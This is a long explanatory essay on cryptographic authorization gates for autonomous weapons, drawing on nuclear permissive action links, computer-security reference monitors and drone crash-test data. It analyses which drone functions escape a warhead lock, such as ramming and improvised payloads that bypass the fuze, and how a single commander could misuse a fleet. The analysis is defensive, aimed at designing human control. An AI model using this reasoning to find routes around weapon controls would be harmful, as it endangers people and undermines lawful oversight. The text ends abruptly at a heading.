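# Authorization Checks on Autonomous Weapons When the Vehicle Itself Can Kill

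## What an authorization gate is, and why it was first placed at the warhead

An authorization gate is a device or program that keeps a physical function of a machine disabled until it has verified a signed order. A signed order is a command with a digital signature, which the machine uses to check that the command came from the people entitled to give it. Several proposals would put such gates in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The obvious place for the gate is the munition. The drone flies as its software directs, but it cannot release or detonate a warhead until it receives a valid order. American nuclear weapons have carried locks on roughly this principle since the 1960s. Whether the same arrangement would keep a fleet of drones under lawful command depends on how much harm a drone can do while its warhead stays locked, for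 example by ramming, crashing, or carrying explosive that somebody has added.

### Why an army of machines would need signed orders

A leader who wants to turn the armed forces against the country needs soldiers to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that automation could remove this check, because drones and robots that fully replace soldiers could take their orders from one person. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones (Business Today, 2026). The Decoder summarized his main concern as too few "fingers on the button".

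Forethought suggests two ways to spread control. An army could keep its ordinary hierarchy, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought offers these as preliminary ideas, and they assume AI well beyond that of 2025. The second also requires machines that can distinguish real approvals from forged ones.

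### Signatures and thresholds

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, while anyone, including the drone, may hold the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the text of the order to produce a short string of data. Verifying software then uses the public key to check whether that string matches the order. Nobody can feasibly produce a string that passes without the private key, and changing one character of the order makes the check fail. An enemy who captures the drone finds only the public key, which can't be used to sign orders.

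If one person held the only private key, the original problem would return. Threshold authorization therefore requires a set number of keyholders, say any three of five, to approve an order before it is valid. No two people can then issue an order, and the force still works if two keyholders die or lose their keys. In the simplest version, each official signs separately and the machine counts the signatures. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, estimates that this takes roughly as much computation as checking one approval, multiplied by the number of approvals. A threshold signature scheme can instead merge the approvals into one compact signature, but it makes signing more complicated and requires extra assumptions about how the keyholders set it up.

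Splitting a key uses mathematics close to school algebra. It takes three points to fix a parabola. Suppose the private key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five officials holds one other point on the curve. Any three can work out the curve and therefore the key. Two of them learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through it and both their points. (Real schemes use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which makes this exact.) FROST, a published protocol, produces a signature without ever assembling the key. In the first round, the participants exchange commitments to single-use random numbers. In the second, each computes a partial signature from their own share, and the partial signatures add up to one ordinary signature.

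Much of the recent engineering comes from firms that guard cryptocurrency, where a forged approval can let someone steal money. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes the life cycle of such a system. At setup, the members receive key material and agree on a policy, and no party learns the full secret. A group that reaches the threshold can produce a proof tied to one message, while a smaller group learns nothing. Members can later renew their shares or replace a colleague without exposing the secret, as an armed force would need to do whenever an official left office.

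The scheme guarantees that enough people approved, but not that they understood what they approved. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that a quorum can endorse a malicious request if all its members rely on one compromised service to tell them what they are signing. It proposes that every usable quorum include an honest participant who verifies the request independently. If any three of five officials can give approval, at least three of the five must be such participants, because with only two, the remaining three could form a quorum of their own.

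### One order, from signature to switch

Suppose a government wants to let twenty loitering munitions attack armored vehicles in a defined area between six and nine in the morning. (A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving on a target.) Staff write the order in a fixed format that gives the serial numbers of the twenty aircraft, the permitted function, the area, the start and expiry times, and a sequence number. Three of the five keyholders each read the order on a separate device and sign it. The order then goes to each aircraft by radio, or by cable before takeoff. The link does not need to be trusted, because any change to the order in transit invalidates the signature.

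The onboard gate checks that the signature matches the stored public key, that the order names this aircraft, that the time is within the window, and that the order number is higher than the last one accepted, which prevents anyone from replaying a recorded order. If every check passes, the gate closes a switch in the circuit that the protected function needs. Until then the switch stays open, even if the gate loses power, and it opens again when the order expires. *AuthGuard-R* recommends similarly narrow approvals for high-risk actions, each bound to the exact robot, mission version, scope and expiry. It also predicts that waiting for people to respond may take far longer than the cryptography, so in fast combat the order would have to be signed well before the shooting.

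A closed switch permits a kind of action, but it is little evidence that conditions still justify that action an hour later. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, considers a loitering munition that loses its datalink and reliable satellite navigation. Oktenli argues that the weapon should lose permissions as soon as the evidence behind them fails, and regain them only after good evidence has persisted. Under that rule, it might lose permission to engage but keep permission to navigate, watch a target or return to a designated area. This is a sensible response to jamming, but it treats the weapon's movement as harmless.

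### The parts of an armed drone

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon system into at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. In a small armed drone, a few parts carry out these functions, and a gate's effect depends on which part it is placed at.

| Part | What it does | What a gate there would stop |
|---|---|---|
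| Motors | Turn the propellers | Powered movement |
| Flight controller | Reads the sensors and sets the motor speeds, following a route or a pilot | Flight altogether, or flight outside set limits |
| Payload mount | Holds the cargo and, on some drones, lets it go | Release of the cargo, though not its carriage |
| Fuze | Sets off the warhead at the intended moment, such as impact | Detonation through the fuze |
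| Safe-and-arm device | The part of the fuze that physically prevents detonation until set conditions occur | Detonation through the fuze |
| Warhead | The explosive and its casing | Nothing directly; a gate acts on it through the fuze |

The word "arming" can cause confusion because drone autopilots use it for enabling the motors to turn, which has nothing to do with arming a warhead. The safe-and-arm device exists to protect the people who store, carry and launch the weapon, under military fuze safety standards, whether or not anyone has signed an order. Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and are destroyed there, usually carry the warhead inside the airframe, so the aircraft has nothing to release and delivers its warhead by crashing.

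A warhead gate controls only release, arming or detonation. A movement gate controls whether, where or how fast the vehicle may move, and would act on the motors or the flight controller. Ungated capacity is the harm a vehicle can still do when every gated function stays disabled. With only a warhead gate, this includes any harm the motors and flight controller can cause using the aircraft's weight and the contents of the mount.

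Proposals have differed for some time on where the check belongs. Musandu (2014) described a "safety switch" for lethal autonomous weapons that could go on the platform, such as an unmanned aircraft, and should also go on each missile it carries. Its coded keys come from sensor data about the target and no official signs them, so the switch checks what the machine is about to attack but not who authorized the attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader check that would evaluate legal rules before each act of an AI agent, a term the paper defines to include drones and autonomous weapons. On devices fitted for it, a chip would hold the machine's credential and apply some of the rules in hardware. Because flying somewhere is also an act, the check would in principle cover movement, though the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

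### Permissive action links

The United States first put coded locks inside nuclear weapons to keep control of bombs stationed with other countries' forces. By the end of the 1950s, American nuclear bombs stood ready on the aircraft of NATO allies. Inspectors found loaded planes on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpit, and at one base the only evidence of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that allies were the original motivation. *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2006) dates the presidential order to deploy them, National Security Action Memorandum 160, to June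 1962.

War on the Rocks describes a permissive action link as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. The earliest links were plain combination locks. Some had four digits so that two people could each hold half the combination, a two-of-two threshold without any cryptography. Later models took six or twelve digits and accepted several different codes, which let commanders unlock chosen groups of weapons with one transmission. Stein and Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, describe how designers guarded against someone bypassing the lock. In the more advanced models, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. Security engineers would call this aim complete mediation, the principle that every access to a protected thing must pass the check.

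The armed services resisted the locks at first, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The services later accepted the locks because these let them scatter weapons in a crisis, out of reach of a surprise attack, and still control their use. A lock that kept the bombers on the ground would have defeated that purpose. Installation was slow, and many tactical weapons still had no links in 1974. By Stein and Feaver's account, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks as late as 1981.

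The link does not stop an aircraft from taking off or a missile from flying. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no links. Turkey controlled the missiles and the United States controlled the warheads. On President Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission. The United States later added separate devices, called coded switch systems, to control release and launch. A bomber crew on alert might take off with the links in its weapons already unlocked and still need another code to use them. The navy for years had no links at sea and relied on procedures that involved several keys and most of a submarine's crew.

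The link does not protect against accidents either. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists other measures for preventing them: sensors that detect the conditions a weapon should encounter on its way to a target, explosive that is hard to set off, and cores that withstand fire. This distinction matters for understanding the two crashes that best show what a nuclear bomb can do without a nuclear explosion.

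### Palomares and Thule

On January 17, 1966, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refueling tanker at about 31,000 feet over Palomares, a village of some 2,000 people in southeastern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. According to the official American account, *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), one bomb landed almost undamaged and another fell into the sea, where the navy recovered it in April. The conventional explosive in the other two detonated on impact, but neither produced a nuclear explosion. One left a crater about 20 feet across and 6 feet deep and scattered parts up to 100 yards away, and the other threw parts as far as 500 yards.

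The bombs were one-point safe, which Place and colleagues define as a chance of no more than one in a million that a detonation at any single point in the high explosive will cause a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Code locks played no part in preventing a nuclear explosion, because they reached the bombers only in the mid-1970s. The accident is therefore useless as a test of permissive action links, but it shows very directly what remains when the nuclear part of a bomb stays inert.

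The remaining damage was local blast and scattered plutonium. Radiation teams mapped contamination across 844 plots covering 385.68 acres (about 156 hectares). Crews hauled away 3,970 truckloads of vegetation and filled 4,810 barrels with contaminated soil and crops for shipment to the United States. At the end of January, 681 American personnel were working on the recovery, which lasted 81 days. The US Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Assessment* records annual medical examinations since 1966, run by the Spanish research center CIEMAT. *Palomares, Spain* describes a 2015 agreement, in doubt again by 2018, to remove about 50,000 cubic meters of contaminated earth.

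The conventional explosive in a bomb releases very little energy compared with the nuclear yield. Brookings' *The Palomares “Broken Arrow”, January 1966* gives the maximum yield of the bomb type as 1.45 megatons, the energy of 1.45 million tons of TNT. Even a full ton of conventional explosive per bomb, a generous assumption, would be less than a millionth of that. The comparison leaves out the plutonium, which does harm in a different way and over decades. But nobody on the ground at Palomares was injured, and a single bomb working as designed would have destroyed the village and much beyond it.

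Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, killing one of the seven crew members. The conventional explosive went off and spread plutonium over the ice, but again there was no nuclear explosion. Crews removed roughly 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The detectors used in Spain picked up only alpha particles, which a blade of grass can block. Drifting snow would have made those detectors useless at Thule, Place and colleagues note, but by then crews had a prototype that measured more penetrating radiation.

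The warhead was the right place for the lock on a nuclear weapon because it held nearly all the lethal capacity. It was also a scarce object that the government built itself and could fit with a lock deep inside, while the aircraft carrying it might belong to someone else. At Palomares, engines and wing sections from two large aircraft fell into back yards and fields over several square miles without hitting anyone. The danger from falling aircraft hardly figures in the reasoning about where to put the lock, because it is negligible compared with that of a megaton explosion.

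In a small drone, the vehicle accounts for a larger share of the total harm, because the warhead has shrunk far more than the aircraft. Each bomb at Palomares had about 1.45 billion times the energy of a warhead with one kilogram of explosive, while a fully loaded B-52 weighs only about twenty thousand times as much as a ten-kilogram drone. Some drones have no warhead to lock, and an improvised payload, meaning explosive or other harmful cargo added outside the approved design, need not be connected to the gate. A lock on the warhead may therefore control less of the harm a small drone can do.

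## Why a check protects only the actions that must pass through it

By the early 1970s, computer security specialists knew that a check could work and still protect too little. The US Air Force wanted to handle secret and unclassified work on the same machines. It had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away from the computer and clearing everyone inside to the same level, but on a shared machine a legitimate user could write programs to reach other people's files. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists that commercial systems had no adequate defense against such a user, and that every team known to have tried to break into one had succeeded.

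### The reference monitor

Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, so that no program reaches anything without a check. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case. Any programs that have to run without the check become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

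The report applies this test to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, and this check worked. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without the memory check. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism. Together with its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

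Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the requirement to check every access complete mediation, and apply it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also explain that it is hard to prove a system prevents all unauthorized use, because this is a negative requirement and proving it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

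A program can leak data even when every access is checked. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs a borrowed program on confidential data and has blocked all unauthorized access. The program can still send its owner the data by encoding them in the bill for its services, or by varying how heavily it loads the machine. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls learning of a similar leak at the research organization MITRE. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental system obeyed its access rules when the system's designer explained that a program could send signals by using up the disk quota. The proof relied on a model of access that did not cover such leaks.

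### From files to vehicles

An armed drone's power to injure people is what needs protection. Someone can use that power through any of the vehicle's physical outputs, meaning anything its electronics can make happen in the world, such as turning the propellers, opening the payload mount or firing the fuze. A warhead gate checks only the path through the munition. Anyone who controls the flight software can fly the aircraft into someone without using the munition, so the gate never receives an order to verify. Longer keys, more honest keyholders and a better switch would not prevent this. An attacker who learns where the gate is can also choose a path that avoids it.

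In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the same two questions in a scheme for authorizing actions that AI systems propose, including physical ones. They ran 100 trials in which 32 simultaneous attempts competed to use one permission, and exactly one attempt succeeded each time. They nevertheless list complete mediation (every action must pass through the check) among the properties that their scheme does not establish, because it depends on the installation and on which other routes to the same effect remain open. A manufacturer could likewise pass every test of a warhead gate without learning whether the aircraft can hurt someone while the gate stays shut.

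Anderson's concept also leaves physical protection of the machine to guards and locked doors. That is reasonable for a computer room but much less so for an army, because a government that turns its drones on its own country owns the hangars and employs the mechanics.

### Ungated capacity

The harm left over after gating needs a definition precise enough to compare one design with another. Let *O* be the set of a vehicle's physical outputs and *G* the outputs behind gates. Let *R*(*O* − *G*) be the set of situations the vehicle can reach, from stated starting conditions, if an attacker may send any command to the ungated outputs while the gated ones stay disabled. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm in situation *x*. The ungated capacity is then

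*C*(*G*) = the maximum of *h*(*x*) over all *x* in *R*(*O* − *G*).

With no gates at all it is *C*(∅), and the share of the worst-case harm that the gates remove is 1 − *C*(*G*)/*C*(∅).

Control engineers already work with sets like *R*. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) ask which states an attacker can reach within the physical limits of a machine's actuators (the parts, such as motors and brakes, that turn commands into movement) and whether any of those states are dangerous. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so they calculate a cautious estimate, an ellipsoid that is certain to contain it. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks (extended preprint)* (2018) tabulates the distance to dangerous states according to which sensors an attacker has compromised. A similar table for ungated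 outputs would show what each possible gate achieves.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review, notes that much of this literature assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system. That assumption fits a commander who has the manuals, though it may be pessimistic for a foreign hacker.

In this example, a parked drone has three outputs (motors, payload mount and fuze) and one munition in the mount. On an invented harm scale, the munition scores 100 if it detonates in a crowd and 5 if it detonates where the drone is parked, since few people are there. Ramming someone scores 2, and dropping the munition unexploded from the air scores 3. If somebody has instead replaced the munition with an improvised payload that does not depend on the drone's fuze, that payload scores 60 in a crowd and 3 where the drone is parked.

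| Gated outputs | Worst harm with the approved munition | Worst harm with the improvised payload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| Mount | 100 | 60 |
| Fuze | 3 | 60 |
| Mount and fuze | 2 | 60 |
| Motors | 5 | 3 |
| Motors, mount and fuze | 0 | 3 |

A gate on the mount alone achieves nothing here, because the munition can detonate while still attached. A fuze gate removes 97 percent of the worst harm with the approved munition but none of it with the improvised payload. The motor gate is slightly less effective than the fuze gate with the approved munition, but it still works with a different load because it keeps any load away from the crowd. An attacker who can choose either load before launch could cause harm of 100 with no gate, 60 with a fuze gate and 5 with a motor gate.

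The improvised payload adds an output that the designer never listed. Lampson thought it necessary to list every channel out of a program and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all. A factory-built drone has few outputs, so listing them is much easier than for an operating system, but anyone with access to the vehicle can add more.

Capacity per vehicle can also be misleading when one person commands a fleet, because small capacities add up. On the same scale, 10,000 drones that can only ram have a total capacity of 20,000, the same as 200 drones with working munitions. Millen similarly notes that a seemingly harmless leak of one bit per second would reveal a 512-bit encryption key in less than nine minutes.

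### Incomplete, worthless, or worse than nothing

Someone who objects that a drone can still ram people might be claiming that the warhead gate is incomplete, worthless, or worse than no gate. People often conflate these claims, although they require very different premises.

The gate is incomplete if even one ungated output can injure someone, however slightly, because *C*(*G*) is then above zero. Completeness also depends on the goal. If a government wanted only to prevent unauthorized detonation of the munitions it issues, the same gate might be complete. For the wider goal of preventing unauthorized killing, ungated motors are enough to make it incomplete. How serious that gap is remains a separate question. Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and advise designers who break one to check that they have dealt with the resulting trouble or that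 it is unimportant. The lock on a hydrogen bomb is acceptable by that standard because, although the aircraft can still crash, the harm would be tiny compared with that of a nuclear explosion.

The gate is worthless only if the remaining harm is about as great as before, the attacker can switch to the remaining path with almost no effort, and the gate has no other use, such as preventing accidental detonation. In the example, the first condition is far from met for the approved munition, where the remaining harm is 3 out of 100. It is closer to being met for an attacker who can change the load, where the remaining harm is 60 out of 100. Much then depends on how hard the change is, which is an empirical question whose answer varies by vehicle.

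The gate is worse than nothing only if it changes people's behavior in ways that cause more harm than it prevents. For example, they might buy more drones, station them closer to cities or dismiss the human guards. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". In the Air Force study *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) says that solving procedural problems while malicious users remain free to attack gives an "illusion of security" along with a real danger of compromise. Both warnings are credible because they come from people who knew the systems of their day, but neither text measures how a partial safeguard changed anyone's behavior.

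If total harm grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, a gate that cuts each vehicle's capacity for harm from 100 to 3 increases total harm only if it leads the government to field more than 33 times as many. A gate that cuts capacity from 100 to 60 increases total harm if the government fields more than about two-thirds more vehicles. False confidence is therefore a serious objection to a gate that removes little of the harm, but a fairly weak one to a gate that removes nearly all of it. Publishing the ungated capacity would also be a less drastic way to correct false confidence than removing the gate.

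### What partial protection can buy

Lampson accepted that blocking every leak might be impractical, and suggested limiting how much information the remaining leaks could carry. A government could likewise accept that a drone can do some harm without passing the authorization check, if it knew that the amount was small.

Partial protection can also make an attack harder. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the work factor, a principle from physical security that compares the resources needed to get around a safeguard with those the attacker has. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. They thought the principle fitted computers imperfectly, because attackers often succeed by finding a design error or waiting for a hardware fault, and nobody can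 reliably estimate how long that takes. Fitting payloads to aircraft is closer to the physical work the principle was devised for, because every vehicle takes people, materials and time. Anand and colleagues use a related measure, the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise, as a rough guide to how likely an attack is.

Without fuze gates, one person who controls the software could attempt a coup by sending a whole fleet to attack with its munitions. If the gates hold, that person would need helpers to modify the aircraft, and the helpers could refuse or tell someone. A coup would then again require some of the human cooperation that automation had made unnecessary.

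Ramming, though, needs no helpers, because the same person could order it with one command to an unmodified fleet. The case for gating only the warhead therefore depends heavily on how much damage those aircraft do on impact.

### Where the comparison with files breaks down

A monitor can block a program's request to read a file before anything happens, but motion comes in degrees, and the same motor command can serve a landing or a ramming. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) describes a check on the commands of a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers. The software checks whether the commands for the frequency of the electrical pulses that drive the motors, and for the length of each motor's pulses, are within an expected range. This could expose a wildly wrong command, but a drone landing on a pad and one coming down on a person may use values from the same range.

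Watching for longer does not entirely solve this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, and the first seconds of an attack may look like the first seconds of a delivery. The rule could be made stricter, for example by forbidding every descent near people. Schneider shows that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but the stricter rule blocks harmless behavior too, and a rule that permits nothing would ground the whole fleet.

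Timing also limits what a check can prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three units, because it can neither make the delivery nor stop the clock. Similarly, a gate cannot instantly stop a moving drone. A drone flying at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so a gate meant to keep it away from a crowd has to intervene at least that far out.

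Refusing a command may also do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems deny access by default, since a mistaken refusal is safe and people notice it quickly. But if a gate refuses all motor commands to a quadcopter in the air, the aircraft falls. The attack in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* relies on this effect by corrupting the control settings, which can stop propellers and bring the quadcopter down. The definition of ungated capacity therefore has to state whether the vehicle starts on the ground or in flight, and what "disabled" means in flight. The drone in the example above was parked, which is why gating its motors seemed to have so little downside.

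Limiting a vehicle's movement is an option between full permission and refusal. Kafash and colleagues calculate artificial limits on actuators that keep dangerous states out of reach while giving up as little performance as possible. In their small numerical example, the limits reduced the maximum strength of one input by about 3 percent and the other by about 28 percent. The limits still protect the system if an attacker takes over the controller, as long as the attacker cannot remove them. Limiting a drone's thrust would not be enough, because a slower drone can still reach a crowd. A speed limit reduces the harm of a collision, and a limit on area or flight time reduces the number of people within reach.

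A movement gate that had to determine a flight's purpose would conflict with Anderson's requirement that the check be small enough to verify. It would need software that recognizes people and predicts where the aircraft is going, which is far harder to test completely than a signature check. A gate that only compared position, speed and time with the limits in a signed order would need much less code, but it would depend on trustworthy position data, and a drone could still ram someone while staying within those limits.

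## Calculations and crash tests of harm without a warhead

A drone whose warhead stays locked can still hit people, buildings and aircraft. How hard it hits depends largely on its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving, which is half its mass times the square of its speed:

*E* = ½*mv*²

Kinetic energy is in joules when mass is in kilograms and speed is in meters per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it.

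### Six vehicles compared

The quadcopter in the table below is a DJI Phantom 2, an older hobby drone. *Risk in the Sky?* (Gregg, 2018) gives its weight as 2.1 pounds (0.95 kilograms), and its manufacturer, DJI (2018), gives its top speed as 15 meters per second. The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American propeller drone that carries missiles and bombs. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a maximum takeoff weight of 4,760 kilograms and a top speed of 240 knots (123 meters per second), and the data sheet from its manufacturer, General Atomics, agrees to within a few kilograms. The other four rows use assumed round numbers to show the scale and do not describe particular models. By convention, a kilogram of TNT releases 4.184 megajoules (MJ, or millions of joules).

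| Vehicle | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | TNT with the same energy | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (Phantom 2) | 0.95 kg | 15 m/s | 107 J | 0.03 g | Published |
| Drone boat | 1,000 kg | 20 m/s | 0.2 MJ | 48 g | Assumed |
| One-way attack drone | 200 kg | 50 m/s | 0.25 MJ | 60 g | Assumed |
| Ground vehicle | 2,000 kg | 20 m/s | 0.4 MJ | 96 g | Assumed |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 4,760 kg | 123 m/s | 36 MJ | 8.6 kg | Published |
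| Jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft | 2,500 kg | 250 m/s | 78 MJ | 19 kg | Assumed |

At full speed, the quadcopter has about as much kinetic energy as a professional pitcher's fastball. A fully loaded Reaper at top speed has more than 300,000 times as much. It would have less after burning fuel or releasing weapons, and possibly more in a dive.

If the one-way attack drone carries 50 kilograms of explosive, the explosive holds about 210 MJ, more than 800 times the kinetic energy of the whole aircraft. More generally, if a fraction *f* of a vehicle's mass is explosive with the energy of TNT, the ratio of explosive energy to kinetic energy is

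*f* × 4,184,000 / (½*v*²).

The ratio of explosive energy to kinetic energy depends only on the vehicle's speed and the fraction of its mass that is explosive, because the total mass cancels out. A vehicle would have to travel at about 2,900 meters per second, more than eight times the speed of sound, to have as much kinetic energy as the energy in its own weight of TNT. A warhead gate controls almost all the energy of a slow vehicle with a large warhead, but a smaller share for a fast aircraft with a small one. A 500-pound bomb, a size the Reaper can carry, contains roughly 90 kilograms of explosive, whose energy is about ten times the kinetic energy of the loaded aircraft. If explosive made up 2 percent of the mass of the jet in the table, its energy would be less than three times the jet's kinetic energy.

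### Why energy is a poor measure of lethality

A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 43 MJ, ten times as much as a kilogram of TNT, but TNT is far more dangerous to someone standing nearby because it releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second. The injury from a collision also depends on more than the amount of energy. An 80-kilogram person jogging at 3 meters per second has 360 joules of kinetic energy, more than three times as much as the quadcopter, but bumping into a jogger rarely fractures a skull because a soft body spreads the force over a larger area and a longer time than a metal motor does.

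A warhead can also injure people the vehicle never touches. For example, one that throws dangerous fragments out to 10 meters covers about 314 square meters, and a miss of 2 meters makes little difference to most of the people in that area. A quadcopter half a meter wide that misses someone by 2 meters does not injure that person. To injure someone by ramming, it has to follow them accurately until contact, and people can duck, run or go indoors. Some weapons are designed to kill by impact, and they depend on precise guidance.

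Accuracy matters less as the vehicle gets bigger. A Reaper has a wingspan of 20 meters, and buildings are stationary targets. A car can also hit several people in succession without being destroyed, which a small drone probably could not. The need for accurate steering therefore protects well against small aircraft but rather poorly against large ones.

### Fuel

Kinetic energy does not measure the harm a fire can do after a crash. *Updated UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation*, a research plan from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists flammable materials such as fuel as a separate hazard from mass and speed. A large aircraft carries far more energy in its fuel than in its motion. The Air Force gives the Reaper's standard fuel capacity as 4,000 pounds (about 1,800 kilograms). Burning all of it would release about 78,000 MJ, more than 2,000 times the aircraft's kinetic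 energy.

That is about as much energy as 19 metric tons of TNT, but the comparison exaggerates the danger. TNT contains its own oxygen, while fuel has to mix with air, so most of the fuel burns over seconds or minutes. Some may soak into the ground or never catch fire. The main danger is to people who cannot get away, such as those inside a building. A drone near the end of a long flight also has much less fuel than one that has just taken off.

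The lithium batteries in small electric drones can create a fire risk after a collision. *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* (Gomez, Olivares and colleagues, 2019) found in physical tests that partly damaged batteries produced heat and sparks, while completely destroyed ones did not. A slower collision can therefore carry a higher fire risk. *Weighing the Damages* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that in some simulated collisions at landing and takeoff speeds, the battery survived and stayed lodged in the struck aircraft.

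A warhead gate does not reduce the fire hazard from a drone's fuel or batteries. A gate that kept the drone parked would keep that hazard away from a target, and loading only as much fuel as a mission needs would limit both the size of a fire and the distance the drone could travel.

### Small drones hitting people

Most of the good evidence on harm to people comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Its first study, announced by Mississippi State University in 2017, identified blunt force trauma as the most significant of three main types of injury from small drones. *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) describes the much more extensive testing that followed. The researchers made drones fail in flight to see how fast and at what angle they fell, then launched drones and other objects weighing 0.75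 to 13.2 pounds (0.34 to 6 kilograms) at crash-test dummies and cadavers under similar conditions.

In 33 drone impacts on four cadavers, the researchers found one fracture. A Phantom 3, slightly heavier than the related drone in the table, hit the front of a head at 71 feet per second (22 meters per second), with about 270 joules of kinetic energy, and left a 5.1-inch crack in the frontal bone. The researchers rated the injury as moderate, and no impact caused an injury they rated as serious or worse.

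Standard car-safety measures had predicted more damage. One of them, the head injury criterion, combines how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. By that measure, five of the impacts each had more than an 85 percent chance of fracturing the skull, so at least four fractures would have been expected. Arterburn and colleagues conclude that older military estimates of how often a falling drone would kill someone are also much too high for small drones that flex on impact.

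One fracture in 33 impacts is weak evidence of a low fracture rate. The impacts were repeated blows to four bodies, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent. Concussion may be much more common. Criteria developed for football players and car occupants suggested that most of the impacts would have caused a concussion, but tests on cadavers cannot confirm this because doctors diagnose concussion partly from speech and movement.

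Small changes in aim greatly changed the severity of the impact. In one test with the Phantom 3, a downward tilt of nine degrees and an offset of two inches reduced head acceleration by 73 percent. On a dummy, moving the point of impact by half an inch changed both the peak acceleration and the head injury criterion by about 30 percent. Most accidental collisions would therefore be milder than the worst case. To do the most damage, an attacker would need to hit a moving head almost squarely, which is hard for a cheap drone.

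Construction mattered too. The eBee+, a fixed-wing drone that weighs nearly as much as the Phantom 3, had a very low risk of causing a skull or neck injury at any speed it could reach. Aircraft with the propeller at the front had more than three times the injury potential of aircraft with it at the back, because the motor and a pointed spinner hit first. A battery or camera that comes loose can be more dangerous than the whole drone at the same energy because it is denser and more rigid.

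The tests leave out the heavier drones that matter most to an armed force, so they are a poor basis for judging whether those drones are safe. Apart from one model slowed by a parachute, every drone that hit a cadaver weighed less than 1.3 kilograms. A ten-kilogram drone at 20 meters per second has 2,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than seven times as much as the Phantom 3 that fractured the skull. The test speeds were also based on falls after a failure, and a drone diving under power might go faster.

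### Injury limits for flight over people

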